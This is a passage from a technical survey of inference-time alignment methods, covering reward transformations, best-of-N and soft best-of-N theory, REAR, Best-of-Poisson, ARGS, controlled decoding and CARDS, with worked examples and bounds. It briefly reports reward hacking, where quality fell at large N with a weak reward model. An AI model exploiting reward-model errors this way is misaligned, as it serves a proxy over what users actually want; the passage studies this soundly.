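With λ = 0.6, one extra point of reward makes up for 1.7 extra points of cost, however harmful the response already is. This works for limiting average harm, but not for an operator who needs every response to have both acceptable reward and acceptable cost.

For that case, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues apply the log-sigmoid to each reward before adding:

u(x,y) = Σ_i log σ(r_i(x,y) − r_i,ref(x)).

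As with a single reward, each term is the log of the probability that the response beats its reference. Adding the logs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements on different goals are independent, the sum is the log of the probability that the response beats the reference on every goal.

They compare a balanced response, which beats the reference 90% of the time on each goal, with a lopsided one, which beats it 45% of the time on one goal and 99% on the other. The raw Bradley–Terry rewards sum to 4.39 for both, so tilting by that sum leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged. The balanced response meets both goals with probability 0.81 and the lopsided one with probability 0.45, so tilting by the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the odds in favour of the balanced response by 1.8.

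Independence here means that, for a given prompt and response, knowing the judgement on one goal does not help predict the judgement on the other. This is a strong assumption, but the example holds without it. However the two judgements are related, the balanced response meets both goals with a probability between 0.80 and 0.90, and the lopsided one with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45, so the ratio is between 1.8 and 2.0.

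Since no term can exceed zero, success on one goal can make up for only a limited amount of failure on another. However helpful a response is, its combined probability cannot exceed its probability of being harmless enough. But this is not a hard limit, because when a response is far below the reference on both goals, the log-sigmoid is almost linear, and a gain on one goal offsets an equal loss on the other.

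Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid sum with best-of-N as well as in training, so part of their evidence applies directly to a fixed model. They drew up to 191 responses from a small PaLM-2 model and ranked them with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A response counted as a win if a larger evaluator scored it above the base model's median on both goals. The log-sigmoid sum improved results more than the best weighted sum of the raw rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. It also selected responses whose two scores were closer together. The log-sigmoid sum did better even when the output stayed close to the base model, where reward hacking is unlikely, so they attribute that gain to requiring both goals.

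The reference values, instead of weights, set the balance between the two goals. Lowering the reference for one goal makes its term level off sooner, so the other goal has more influence on decoding. In the best-of-N test, both references were the base model's median score.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) use a different curve for a similar purpose. In their main experiment, they doubled the slope of the harmlessness reward below a threshold, made it logarithmic above, and added the unchanged helpfulness reward. They compared Gemma 2B trained on this sum with the same model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, a larger Gemma model chose the new version 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. They did not test the curve on a fixed model, but a decoder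 could use it because it needs only the two scores and a threshold.

### Reweighting a stated preference

Sometimes the second goal is a preference that the user has put into words, such as "I dislike games" before asking for enjoyable ways to study mathematics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, score responses to such requests without any separate reward model. For a question x, a stated preference p and a weight w (which they call λ), the score of a response is

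S(y) = (1 − w) log π_base(y|x) + w log π_base(y|x,p).

This is the same as

S(y) = log π_base(y|x) + w log[π_base(y|x,p) / π_base(y|x)].

The first term is high when the response is a likely answer to the question alone, and the second is high when stating the preference makes the response more likely. At w = 1, the score is the response's log-probability under the full prompt. A larger w gives the preference more influence than it has by default.

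Suppose a response that suggests games has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −42 with it, and one that suggests a study group has −45 without it and −44 with it. At w = 1, the games response scores higher, with −42 against −44. At w = 20, the study group response scores higher, with −25 against −80. The choice switches from games to the study group at w = 1.67.

The derivation treats the language model as if it were already optimal for a hidden reward. This reward is r₀ without the preference and r₀ + αr_p with it, where r_p measures how well the response fits the preference and α is the model's built-in weight on r_p. REAR replaces α with a larger weight, and w is the ratio of the new weight to α. Inverting the tilt expresses both rewards in terms of log-probabilities, plus terms that depend only on the text so far. These extra terms cancel when the decoder compares complete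 responses to the same prompt.

This decomposition holds for any model because Zhang and colleagues define r_p as the scaled difference between the two rewards. That doesn't show that the difference measures what the user cares about, so the case for REAR depends on the experiments. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared REAR with greedy decoding and with best-of-16 in which the model judges its own responses. REAR was applied both in best-of-16 and in a tree search that scores partial responses line by line. The benchmarks were PrefEval, which measures how well a model follows preferences from earlier in a conversation, Multifaceted Bench, which tests responses to detailed individual requirements, and Ping-Pong, which tests role-playing.

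| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Best-of-16, self-judged | Best-of-16 with REAR | Tree search with REAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrefEval, explicit preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, implicit preference, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, implicit preference, free response | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
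| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

The gains are clear on PrefEval and small on the other two benchmarks. REAR also did better than best-of-16 with an external 8B reward model on three of four tasks. It was faster, at 2.8 seconds per response compared with 4.7 for best-of-16, because scoring requires only one extra pass through the same language model. Greedy decoding took 0.2 seconds.

The reweighting's own share of the gain is less certain. The best-of-16 experiments tried weights of 3, 10, 20 and 50, but not w = 1, which would have shown the effect of simply choosing the most probable of the 16 responses. In the tree search on Ping-Pong, w = 1 gave the best result, so the reweighting contributed nothing there. Results on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 are more favourable. Greedy decoding solved 74.6% of the problems. Best-of-16 with REAR solved 82.6% when the stated preference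 was to work rigorously and double-check, but 74.8% when it was to act as a creative fiction writer. The gain therefore depends on a relevant preference, although part of it may come from the instruction to double-check, which was also in the prompt used to generate the candidates.

Zhang and colleagues recommend w = 20 as a default, and tuning w on held-out data gave the same value in most cases. As w rises, responses fit the preference better but become less helpful. Unlike LARA, REAR has no target from which to calculate the weight, so an operator with a minimum standard for helpfulness has to find the largest acceptable w by testing.

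REAR helps less in long conversations. When about 1,000 tokens of other conversation separated an explicit preference from the question, best-of-16 with REAR raised the PrefEval score from 13.3 to 29.9. At about 16,000 tokens, it raised the score only from 4.0 to 5.6. REAR can select only from the responses the model generates, and at that length few of them take the preference into account.

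## Selecting among complete responses with a transformed reward

Best-of-N returns whichever of its N candidate responses has the highest reward. Applying a strictly increasing function T to the rewards doesn't change which response it returns, because T(a) > T(b) exactly when a > b. This holds even if T differs from prompt to prompt, since best-of-N never compares responses to different prompts.

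Min-max scaling, the log-sigmoid, the bounded sigmoid and the SRS sigmoid are all strictly increasing, so none of them changes which response best-of-N selects when there is a single reward. Any reported improvement from one of them must come from something else, such as different random draws. In the political example, best-of-16 returns the neutral response whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 81% of the time, whether the two rewards are 1 and 2 or 0 and 3.

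### When a transformation matters

Suppose the base model has produced these four candidates.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | −40 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −41 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −41 |
| D | 5 | 0.5 | −46 |

The next table shows which candidate the decoder returns under several selection rules.

| Selection rule | Original rewards | Transformed rewards |
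| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest helpfulness | D | D, for any strictly increasing function |
| Highest helpfulness | D | C and D tie, with a hard threshold at 2.5 |
| Random, in proportion to exp(helpfulness) | D 83%, C 11% | D 70%, C 25%, with the sigmoid 4σ(2(r − 2.5)) |
| Highest sum of helpfulness and harmlessness | D | C, with log-sigmoids and references of 2 and 1 |
| Highest helpfulness plus half the log-probability | C | D, with helpfulness doubled |

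A hard threshold is not strictly increasing, so it can create ties, and the choice among tied candidates then depends on their order or on chance. Percentiles estimated from a small sample have the same problem, because all candidates that beat every reference response tie. Rounding can also create ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model software, σ(u) rounds to 1 once u exceeds about 6.2, so with α = 2, all candidates more than about 3.1 points above the cut-off would get the same reward.

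The last row shows that doubling the reward can change which response is selected when the score also includes log-probability, because it gives the reward more weight relative to that term. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino study scores of this kind. Adding a multiple of the log-probability is equivalent to changing the base model's temperature, which sharpens or flattens its distribution before the reward tilts it.

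### The reward that best-of-N implies

Best-of-N has an implicit reward of its own. Let F be a response's percentile, the share of base-model responses that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the percentiles of base-model responses are uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is at most u only if all N candidates have percentiles of at most u, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density N·u^(N−1), so the output distribution is

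π_N(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × N × F^(N−1) = π_base(y|x) × exp((N−1) log F + log N).

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) points out that this is a tilted distribution. Its reward is log F instead of r, and N − 1 acts as the reward strength. The log N term is the same for every response. Balashankar and colleagues note that training a model on the log of the percentile leads to the objective others use to train a model to imitate best-of-N.

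The implied reward levels off at high percentiles. Best-of-4 multiplies the odds of choosing a median response over a 10th-percentile one by 125. The factor is 5.8 for a 90th-percentile response over the median, and only 1.3 for a 99th-percentile response over a 90th-percentile one. With N = 64, the last factor is about 400, so the levelling off gives little protection against an overrated top response when N is large.

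Because log F depends only on rank, best-of-N can't account for how much better one response is than another. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of three responses with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 achieves an average reward of 0.24 at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. At the same divergence, tilting by the reward itself achieves 0.32, because it puts more weight on the rare response that is far better than the others.

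### How far best-of-N moves the output

The KL divergence from the base model is the average of log(N·U^(N−1)), where U is the selected response's reward percentile. The average of log U is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N for any prompt and reward model.

The table compares best-of-N with the best possible result at the same divergence. As before, tilting by the percentile gives the highest win rate, and tilting by the reward gives the highest average reward. The last two columns show the gain over the base model in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores.

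| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-N | Best possible win rate | Reward gain of best-of-N | Best possible reward gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Best-of-N is almost optimal for win rate, as judged by the reward model, but falls 7–9% short of the possible gain in average reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that, among methods that can only draw and score samples, best-of-N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor but suboptimal for expected reward.

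Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log N − (N−1)/N is only an upper bound on the divergence when the set of responses is finite, although many papers present it as exact. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, best-of-N can at most always choose the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and keeps growing with N. The exact probability of a response is F^N − G^N, where G is the share of base-model responses that score strictly lower. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write this probability as the base probability times two factors, the second of which equals N in the continuous case.

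The formula is usually accurate for long responses. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is 0.008 nats for N = 64 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For short factual answers, the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence. Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator for such cases that needs only N and the base probability of the returned response. Ties in the reward also lower the divergence. If the reward is a hard threshold that 25% of base-model responses pass, the divergence stays below log 4, or 1.39 nats, at any N.

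Best-of-N also limits the increase in each response's probability to a factor of N, because a response must be among the N draws to be selected. Under best-of-64, the garbled response that the base model produces once in a million draws could have a probability of at most 64 in a million, however high its score. Unlike the range cap, this limit applies only to increases, so best-of-N can still reduce the probability of a low-scoring response almost to zero.

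### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N picks one of its N candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/β), so the choice depends on the size of each reward as well as its rank. As β approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as β grows without limit, it approaches sampling from the base model.

Sampling from the exact tilt would require Z, the average of exp(r/β) over all base-model responses. Soft best-of-N effectively replaces Z with the average over its N candidates, which becomes more accurate as N grows. The guarantee from Verdun and colleagues is

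KL(π_r ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + V/N),

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) over base-model responses, divided by Z². Since log(1 + z) is at most z, the bound is at most V/N.

The proof has two steps. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so soft best-of-N gives each response a probability of at least

π_base(y|x) × exp(r/β) × N / (exp(r/β) + (N−1)Z).

Substituting this into the KL divergence gives the average of log(exp(r/β)/Z) under the tilted distribution. By Jensen's inequality, this is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β)/Z under the same distribution. That average is 1 + V, so the KL divergence is at most log(1 + V).

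In the political example with rewards of 1 and 2 and β = 1, the exact tilt gives the neutral response a probability of 0.232, and V is 0.19.

| N | Probability of the neutral response | KL divergence from the tilt (nats) | Guaranteed maximum (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.177 | 0.0095 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.202 | 0.0027 | 0.024 |
| 16 | 0.216 | 0.0007 | 0.012 |

The actual divergence is well below the guarantee and falls faster as N grows. Each doubling of N roughly halves the error in the probability and cuts the divergence to between a quarter and a third. When there are finitely many possible responses, the error in each probability shrinks as 1/N, so the divergence shrinks as 1/N². The guarantee still holds as an upper limit, but this example contradicts the claim by Verdun and colleagues that the 1/N rate cannot be improved in general.

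### What the constant hides

A rate of 1/N is of little use if V is very large. For rewards between 0 and B, with k = exp(B/β) as before, V is at most (k−1)²/(4k). With k = 4, this bound is 0.56, and 16 candidates guarantee a divergence below 0.04 nats. With k of about 25,000, which the controlled decoding settings implied for the ten sample scores, V can exceed 6,000, and guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats would take about 60,000 candidates. The divergence is at most ε if k ≤ 1 + 4Nε. For ε = 0.1, this allows k up to 7.4 with 16 candidates and up to 26.6 with 64.

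The worst case occurs when good answers are rare and the reward strength is high enough to make them common. The next table assumes a threshold reward and shows roughly how many candidates are enough to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats.

| Largest change in odds, k | 10% of responses are good | 1% are good | 0.1% are good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 71 | 233 | 78 |
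| 10,000 | 86 | 923 | 7,850 |

The numbers in the first row are small because the tilt itself rarely returns a good answer. With k = 4 and 0.1% good answers, it does so only 0.4% of the time, so soft best-of-N can match it closely without finding rare answers often. With k = 10,000, the tilt returns a good answer 91% of the time, which requires multiplying the probability of a good answer by 909. Soft best-of-N, like best-of-N, can multiply that probability by at most N, so 16 candidates cannot come close. Operators should therefore check how often the tilt would return a good answer as well as how closely the decoder follows the tilt.

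A practical reason to bound a reward before soft selection is that a single response with an extreme score can dominate V. A bounded transformation keeps V below a known value.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino show that the guarantee also holds when the score includes log-probabilities or the scores of several models. V must then be computed from the combined score, and it can be much larger. If base-model log-probabilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 nats, giving them a weight of one half makes V about 70 billion, even without any reward.

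### What smoothing does about reward errors

The guarantee compares soft best-of-N with a tilt by the learned reward, so it provides no assurance about true quality. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret, which is the gap in average true reward between the best possible responses and those the decoder returns. With the reward strength written as 1/β, their bound is

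√ε × (√C_r + √C_u) + 2R × √(½ log(1 + (C_r − 1)/N)) + β log C_u.

Here R is the largest possible reward, and ε measures the reward model's squared error. C_r is 1 divided by the base model's probability of producing a response with the highest learned reward, and C_u is the same for the true reward. The first term comes from errors in the reward model, the second from having too few candidates, and the third from not always choosing the top one.

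For ordinary best-of-N, the third term disappears, but ε becomes the largest squared error over all responses. At a lower strength, ε is closer to the average squared error. Smoothing therefore gives a better bound when the reward model is accurate on most responses and badly wrong on a few. If the reward model has no error, ordinary best-of-N has the better bound.

The bound is useful for seeing this trade-off but not for choosing N or β. If the best responses have a combined probability of 0.1%, R = 1 and N = 64, the second term alone is 2.4, although the regret cannot exceed 1. A smaller upper bound for soft best-of-N also doesn't prove that its actual regret is smaller.

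Aminian and colleagues also bound the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the base model by log(N / (1 + (N−1)/k)). The bound approaches log N at high strength and log k for large N, so raising only N or only the strength has a limited effect on the divergence. The bound is loose. It is 1.21 nats for N = 16 and k = 4, while the exact tilt can diverge from the base model by at most 0.234 nats at that k.

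Their experiment supports the argument about errors. A small open model, Olmo-2 1B, answered adversarial prompts, and another language model judged the responses. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, which is a case of reward hacking. Soft selection reduced the decline.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative, Best-of-Poisson, whose only setting is μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, generates that many candidates and returns the one with the highest reward.

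The winner's percentile u has density (1 + μu) × exp(μ(u − 1)), which is close to the exponential shape of a tilt by the percentile. At the same average percentile, the KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the best such tilt. For ordinary best-of-N, the excess reaches about 0.023 nats, at N = 3, so the improvement is small. The greater benefit is finer control, because μ can be any positive number while N must be a whole number.

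Khalaf and colleagues' claim that Best-of-Poisson nearly matches the optimal tilted distribution depends on their assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed. They argue that this assumption loses little generality because one can convert rewards to percentiles, but the conversion changes the target distribution. Best-of-Poisson returns the highest-scoring candidate, so a strictly increasing transformation of the reward changes the tilted distribution but not Best-of-Poisson's output. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates the distribution tilted by the percentile, and it cannot be close to the tilted distribution for every reward that ranks responses in the same order.

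Best-of-Poisson also steers less than best-of-N for the same average number of candidates. With an average of four, it has a win rate of 77% at a KL divergence of 0.49 nats, compared with 80% at 0.64 nats for best-of-4.

### What selection costs

These methods generate every candidate in full and score each one. For a 128-token response, best-of-64 generates up to 8,192 tokens and calls the reward model 64 times. ARGS generates only one response but calls the reward model 1,280 times. Transforming the reward adds almost no computation to soft selection, because the cut-off or percentiles can come from the scores the candidates already have.

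The N candidate responses do not depend on one another, so an operator with enough hardware can process the prompt once, generate them in parallel, and score each with the reward model as soon as it is complete. The waiting time is then close to that of the longest candidate, although the total computation still grows with N. Parallel hardware doesn't always prevent the extra computation from adding delay. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, best-of-16 was much slower than greedy decoding.

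An operator can instead draw responses one at a time and stop at the first whose reward passes a threshold. If a quarter of base-model responses pass, this takes four draws on average. Beirami and colleagues' formulas give this method a win rate of 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4, but a KL divergence of 1.39 nats instead of 0.64. Stopping at a threshold therefore gets more reward than best-of-N from the same number of draws, but less at the same divergence. With a threshold, the draws also have to run in sequence, or in batches that may generate more responses than necessary.

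### What selection cannot reach

Selection can only return a response that the base model generated, so transforming the reward does not help when all the candidates are bad. If acceptable responses have a combined probability of 0.1%, 64 candidates include at least one only 6% of the time, and a 50% chance requires 693 candidates.

Takakura and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training removes the variety among responses that selection depends on. The possible responses are numbers from 0 to 1, one reward is highest at 0, and the other is highest at 1. A model trained on the average of the two rewards, with no KL penalty, always answers 0.5. Best-of-N then returns 0.5 for either reward, whatever N is.

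Response length makes the problem worse if quality builds up token by token. Verdun and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which tokens are independent and a response's reward is the average of its token rewards, each between 0 and 1. Nearly all long responses then score close to the mean. Finding a 128-token response that scores at least 0.2 above the mean takes at least 28,000 draws on average, and finding a 256-token one takes at least 780 million. By contrast, if each token is equally likely to score 0 or 1, drawing two options per token and keeping the better one raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.75 at any length. Verdun and colleagues stress that real language does not satisfy these assumptions, and that scoring every step can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

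## Steering token by token with a transformed reward

A token-level decoder favours promising tokens at every step, so it can build a response that the base model would almost never produce in one draw. But the reward model scores finished responses, and the decoder has to choose each token before the response is finished.

### What exact steering requires

Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and let v be a candidate for the next token. Adding up the tilted distribution over every response that begins with s and then v gives the exact next-token probability:

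π_r(v|s) = π_base(v|s) × W(s,v) / W(s).

Here W(s,v) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s followed by v, and W(s) is the same average over completions of s alone. At the start of a response, W(s) equals Z(x). In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) write the same probability as a ratio of two sums over continuations, which have far too many terms to compute.

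Practical decoders replace the exact value of a token, β log W(s,v), with an approximation that takes less compute. ARGS uses the reward model's score for the text up to and including v, as if the response ended there. Controlled decoding trains a network to predict the average reward of the base model's completions and uses that prediction. The average doesn't reflect how widely the outcomes vary, but the exact value does, because exp(r/β) gives the best outcomes extra weight.

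*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the token with the higher average reward does not lead to the best response. After token A, the base model produces a response with reward 6 or one with reward −6, equally often. After token B, it always produces a response with reward 4. Controlled decoding uses the average reward, which is 0 for A and 4 for B, so it favours B even though the best response begins with A. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the value of a partial response should not depend on the base model. They propose using the reward of the best possible completion, which is 6 for A.

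That conclusion goes too far if the operator wants to stay close to the base model, because the exact value depends on both the base model and the reward strength. At strength 1, the exact value is 5.3 for A and 4 for B. At strength 0.2, it is 3.0 for A, so B is better. A becomes better than B above a strength of about 0.34. The average is the right value when steering is very weak, and the best completion is the right value only as the strength goes to infinity.

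The average is a better substitute when the reward is bounded. If rewards run from 0 to B, the network predicts the average correctly, and k = exp(B/β) is 4, then controlled decoding's odds between two tokens are within a factor of 1.26 of the exact odds. With k = 25,000, they can be off by a factor of about 900.

### SRS in ARGS

ARGS adds each candidate token's weighted partial score to its log-probability and normally picks the token with the highest total. A second version draws a token at random, favoring those with higher totals. In tests by Khanov and colleagues with LLaMA-7B, picking the highest total gave a higher average reward (6.87 against 6.56), while random drawing gave more varied text (a diversity score of 0.77 against 0.67). Considering 40 candidates instead of ten made little difference.

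GPT-4 rated greedy ARGS at least as good as unsteered greedy decoding in 64% of comparisons, but at least as good as random sampling from the base model's 40 most probable tokens in only 54%. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from the weakness of unsteered greedy decoding, which tends to produce repetitive text. Both figures include ties.

SRS transforms the partial scores first, using a cut-off that it recomputes at every token with the candidates weighted by their base probabilities. Suppose three candidates have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 and rewards of 1, 2.2 and 5. The reward strength is 0.5, k is clipped at 2, α is 2, and the effective bound is 4, the range of the scores. The cut-off gives double weight to the second and third tokens:

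(0.6 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 2.2 + 2 × 0.05 × 5) / (0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.05) = 2.42 / 1.3 = 1.86.

| Token | Base probability | Original reward | Total with original reward | Transformed reward | Total with transformed reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.60 | 1.0 | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.21 |
| Second | 0.30 | 2.2 | −0.10 | 2.65 | 0.12 |
| Third | 0.05 | 5.0 | −0.50 | 3.99 | −1.00 |

ARGS picks the first token with the original reward but the second with the transformed reward, because the sigmoid widens the reward gap between the first two tokens from 1.2 to 2.0 and narrows the gap between the last two from 2.8 to 1.3.

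With the original reward, raising the strength can also make the decoder choose the second token, but only between about 0.58 and 0.64. Above that range, it chooses the improbable third token, whose high score may be an error. With the transformed reward, it chooses the second token at any strength from 0.34 to 1.34, so the choice in this example is much less sensitive to the strength.

The choice depends on how the decoder computes the cut-off. Without the clip, k would be 7.4, the cut-off would be 2.45, and the first token would narrowly win. The first token would also win if the decoder left the base probabilities out of the calculation, which would put the cut-off at 3.30.

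Theorem 1 concerns the average reward of complete responses, while SRS in ARGS applies the same formula to text extended by one token. Even an exact cut-off would therefore optimise only the next partial score, so the theorem does not guarantee that either cut-off leads to better finished responses.

### SRS in controlled decoding

Most of the work in controlled decoding happens before any user sends a prompt. Wang and colleagues drew ten responses from the base model for each of 10,000 prompts, scored them, and trained a network to predict the final reward from the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each token. The training target for the last token is the reward of the response. For every earlier token, the target is the average of the network's reward predictions over the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Repeated training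 passes spread information about the final reward back to the beginning of the response. At decoding time, the network's predictions replace the partial scores in ARGS.

SRS changes only the stored rewards that the network learns from, so decoding is no slower. Transforming the rewards before training gives different results from transforming the network's predictions afterwards. In the ten-score example with the controlled decoding settings, scores of 1 and 5.5 become 0.26 and 6.56. If a partial response leads to each score half the time, the network should predict the average transformed score, 3.41. Transforming the average original score, 3.25, would give 3.62.

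With a hard threshold, the prediction is B times the probability p that the finished response will pass the cut-off. The exact weight W(s,v) is then 1 + (k − 1)p, so an operator using a fixed B could calculate this weight from the prediction and correct the approximation in controlled decoding. The correction would no longer be exact with the smoothed reward, because that reward takes more than two values.

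A threshold can also change which token ranks higher in the example with outcomes of 6, −6 and 4. If the base model is equally likely to choose A and B, the optimal cut-off rises above 4 once k exceeds 5. Only the response worth 6 then passes the cut-off, so the network ranks A above B. With k clipped at 2, the cut-off is 3.14 and the network still ranks B above A.

### The failure on Llama3-8B-Instruct

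Controlled decoding failed on one of the two main language models that Wang and colleagues tested, even with the original reward. On HH-RLHF with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average reward fell quickly as the strength increased, noticeably even at low strengths. With a different reward model, UltraRM-13B, performance was more stable, but the best setting raised the average by only 0.06. Doubling the training data and trying other learning rates and network designs did not help, so Wang and colleagues left out the results for controlled decoding on Llama.

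ARGS raised the average reward on the same model and dataset from −0.24 to 1.87 without a transformation. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama's responses to the training prompts differed too much from its responses to the test prompts for the network to generalise. With Qwen3-8B, however, a network trained on SHP generalised to HH-RLHF and to a set of harmful questions, where SRS still had the highest average reward of the methods compared.

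Greedy decoding may also have contributed. If the predictions were exact and the decoder sampled from the resulting probabilities, the average reward could not fall below the base model's, because every step would favour tokens with better expected outcomes. This guarantee does not cover greedy decoding, because the network predicts what happens when the base model samples the rest of the response. Sampling with the same network would show whether greedy decoding was the cause, and comparing predictions with the rewards of actual completions on new prompts would test the network directly. Without these checks, the failure is weak evidence of the "fundamental limitation" that Wang and colleagues see in controlled decoding, but it shows that an operator has to test the network before transforming its rewards.

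### Scores for unfinished text

ARGS avoids training a prediction network by scoring unfinished responses with the reward model, which may never have been trained on them. Rashid and colleagues proved in 2024 that training on comparisons of complete responses does not constrain the scores of partial ones. A reward model could give every unfinished response a score of 0 and still fit the comparison data perfectly, in which case ARGS would steer only the last token.

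The theorem shows what can happen, but real reward models usually do better, since ARGS often raises the final reward. In a test on English–German translation, however, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 to 29.4. Using a reward model trained on partial responses instead raised it to 33.2. The standard errors were about 3.5, so these differences are only suggestive.

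Rashid and colleagues use that second reward model in PARGS, their variant of ARGS. They cut both responses in each comparison to the same length and train the reward model to score the beginning of the preferred response higher. With unlimited data, the difference between the scores of two beginnings predicts how often responses with one beginning beat responses with the other in the preference data.

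| Method | Average reward, Reddit summaries (GPT2-large) | Average reward, HH dialogue (Llama-2-7B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 |

PARGS clearly helped on summaries. On dialogue, its advantage over ARGS was only half a standard error, and best-of-10 did far better than any token-level method. PARGS samples its tokens, while ARGS chooses them greedily. A greedy version of PARGS scored 2.06 on summaries, so better partial scores account for only part of the improvement.

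Labels taken from the whole response can also mislead. In a counterexample from the 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues, one beginning leads to three responses, the best one and two poor ones. Each is compared with a middling response that begins differently, and only the best one beats it. The shared beginning therefore wins only one comparison in three, and PARGS learns to score the middling response's beginning higher.

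Their own method, FaRMA, trains on comparisons of complete responses and also requires the score of a partial response to equal the highest score available one token later. It follows that the score of each partial response is the reward of its best completion. Because an increasing function does not change which completion is best, an operator could apply an increasing transformation to FaRMA's scores after training, which is not possible with the averages in controlled decoding. However, FaRMA gives full credit for a completion that the base model may almost never produce. GenARM, which Wang and colleagues cite, instead learns a reward for each token.

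### Scoring at natural breaks

Another remedy is to call the reward model only where the text forms a complete unit. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CARDS, which generates tokens until the base model becomes uncertain about the next one, often at the start of a new phrase or idea, and then scores the text so far. If the score r reaches a target τ, CARDS keeps the new segment. Otherwise it keeps the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β), and draws a replacement if the segment is rejected. The target starts slightly above the score of the prompt and rises as the response gets longer.

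The CARDS acceptance rule in effect transforms the reward by capping it at the target τ, because accepted segments follow the base distribution tilted by the smaller of r and τ. The rule sets no lower limit on the reward. Wang and colleagues did not test SRS with CARDS.

CARDS depends on partial scores being informative, and the evidence conflicts on whether they are. With LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues found that scores at these natural breaks were nearly as accurate as scores for complete responses and correlated strongly with the final reward. *TreeBoN* (2024) tested responses of more than 128 tokens, scored after about a third of their length, and found little correlation even when the segments were complete. Length may explain the difference, since in a longer response more text follows an early score and can change the final one. An operator can test whether partial scores are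 informative with little computation, by cutting finished responses at the points where the decoder would score them and comparing the partial scores with the final ones.

CARDS can also make responses to the same prompt more alike. In 2025 tests, Rashid and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and measured their overlap on a scale where 1 means identical. On HH dialogue, the overlap was 0.86 for CARDS and 0.29 for the base model. Li and colleagues reported good diversity, but they counted repeated phrases within each response, which cannot detect near-identical responses to the same prompt.

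### How far the output can move

Wang and colleagues prove that a token-level decoder with rewards between 0 and B stays within TB/β nats of the base model, where T is the maximum number of tokens (Proposition 1). Their main text describes the bound as proportional to B/β, but the proof includes the factor T. Each step can raise a token's probability by a factor of up to exp(B/β), and these factors multiply over the response.

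For ARGS on HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues used B = 15 and a strength of 0.5. With T = 128, the bound is 960 nats, which is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. By comparison, tilting complete responses with the same B and strength gives a bound of 7.5 nats, and best-of-64 moves the output by about 3 nats.

The effective bound tightens the limit, but the limit is still loose. If the effective bound is 4 at every step, as in the worked example, the KL divergence is at most 0.47 nats per token, or 61 nats for the 128-token response. Actual divergence in ARGS can come close to this. For example, if every step offers two equally likely tokens with transformed rewards of 0 and 4, sampling at strength 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.33 nats per token, or 42 nats for the response.

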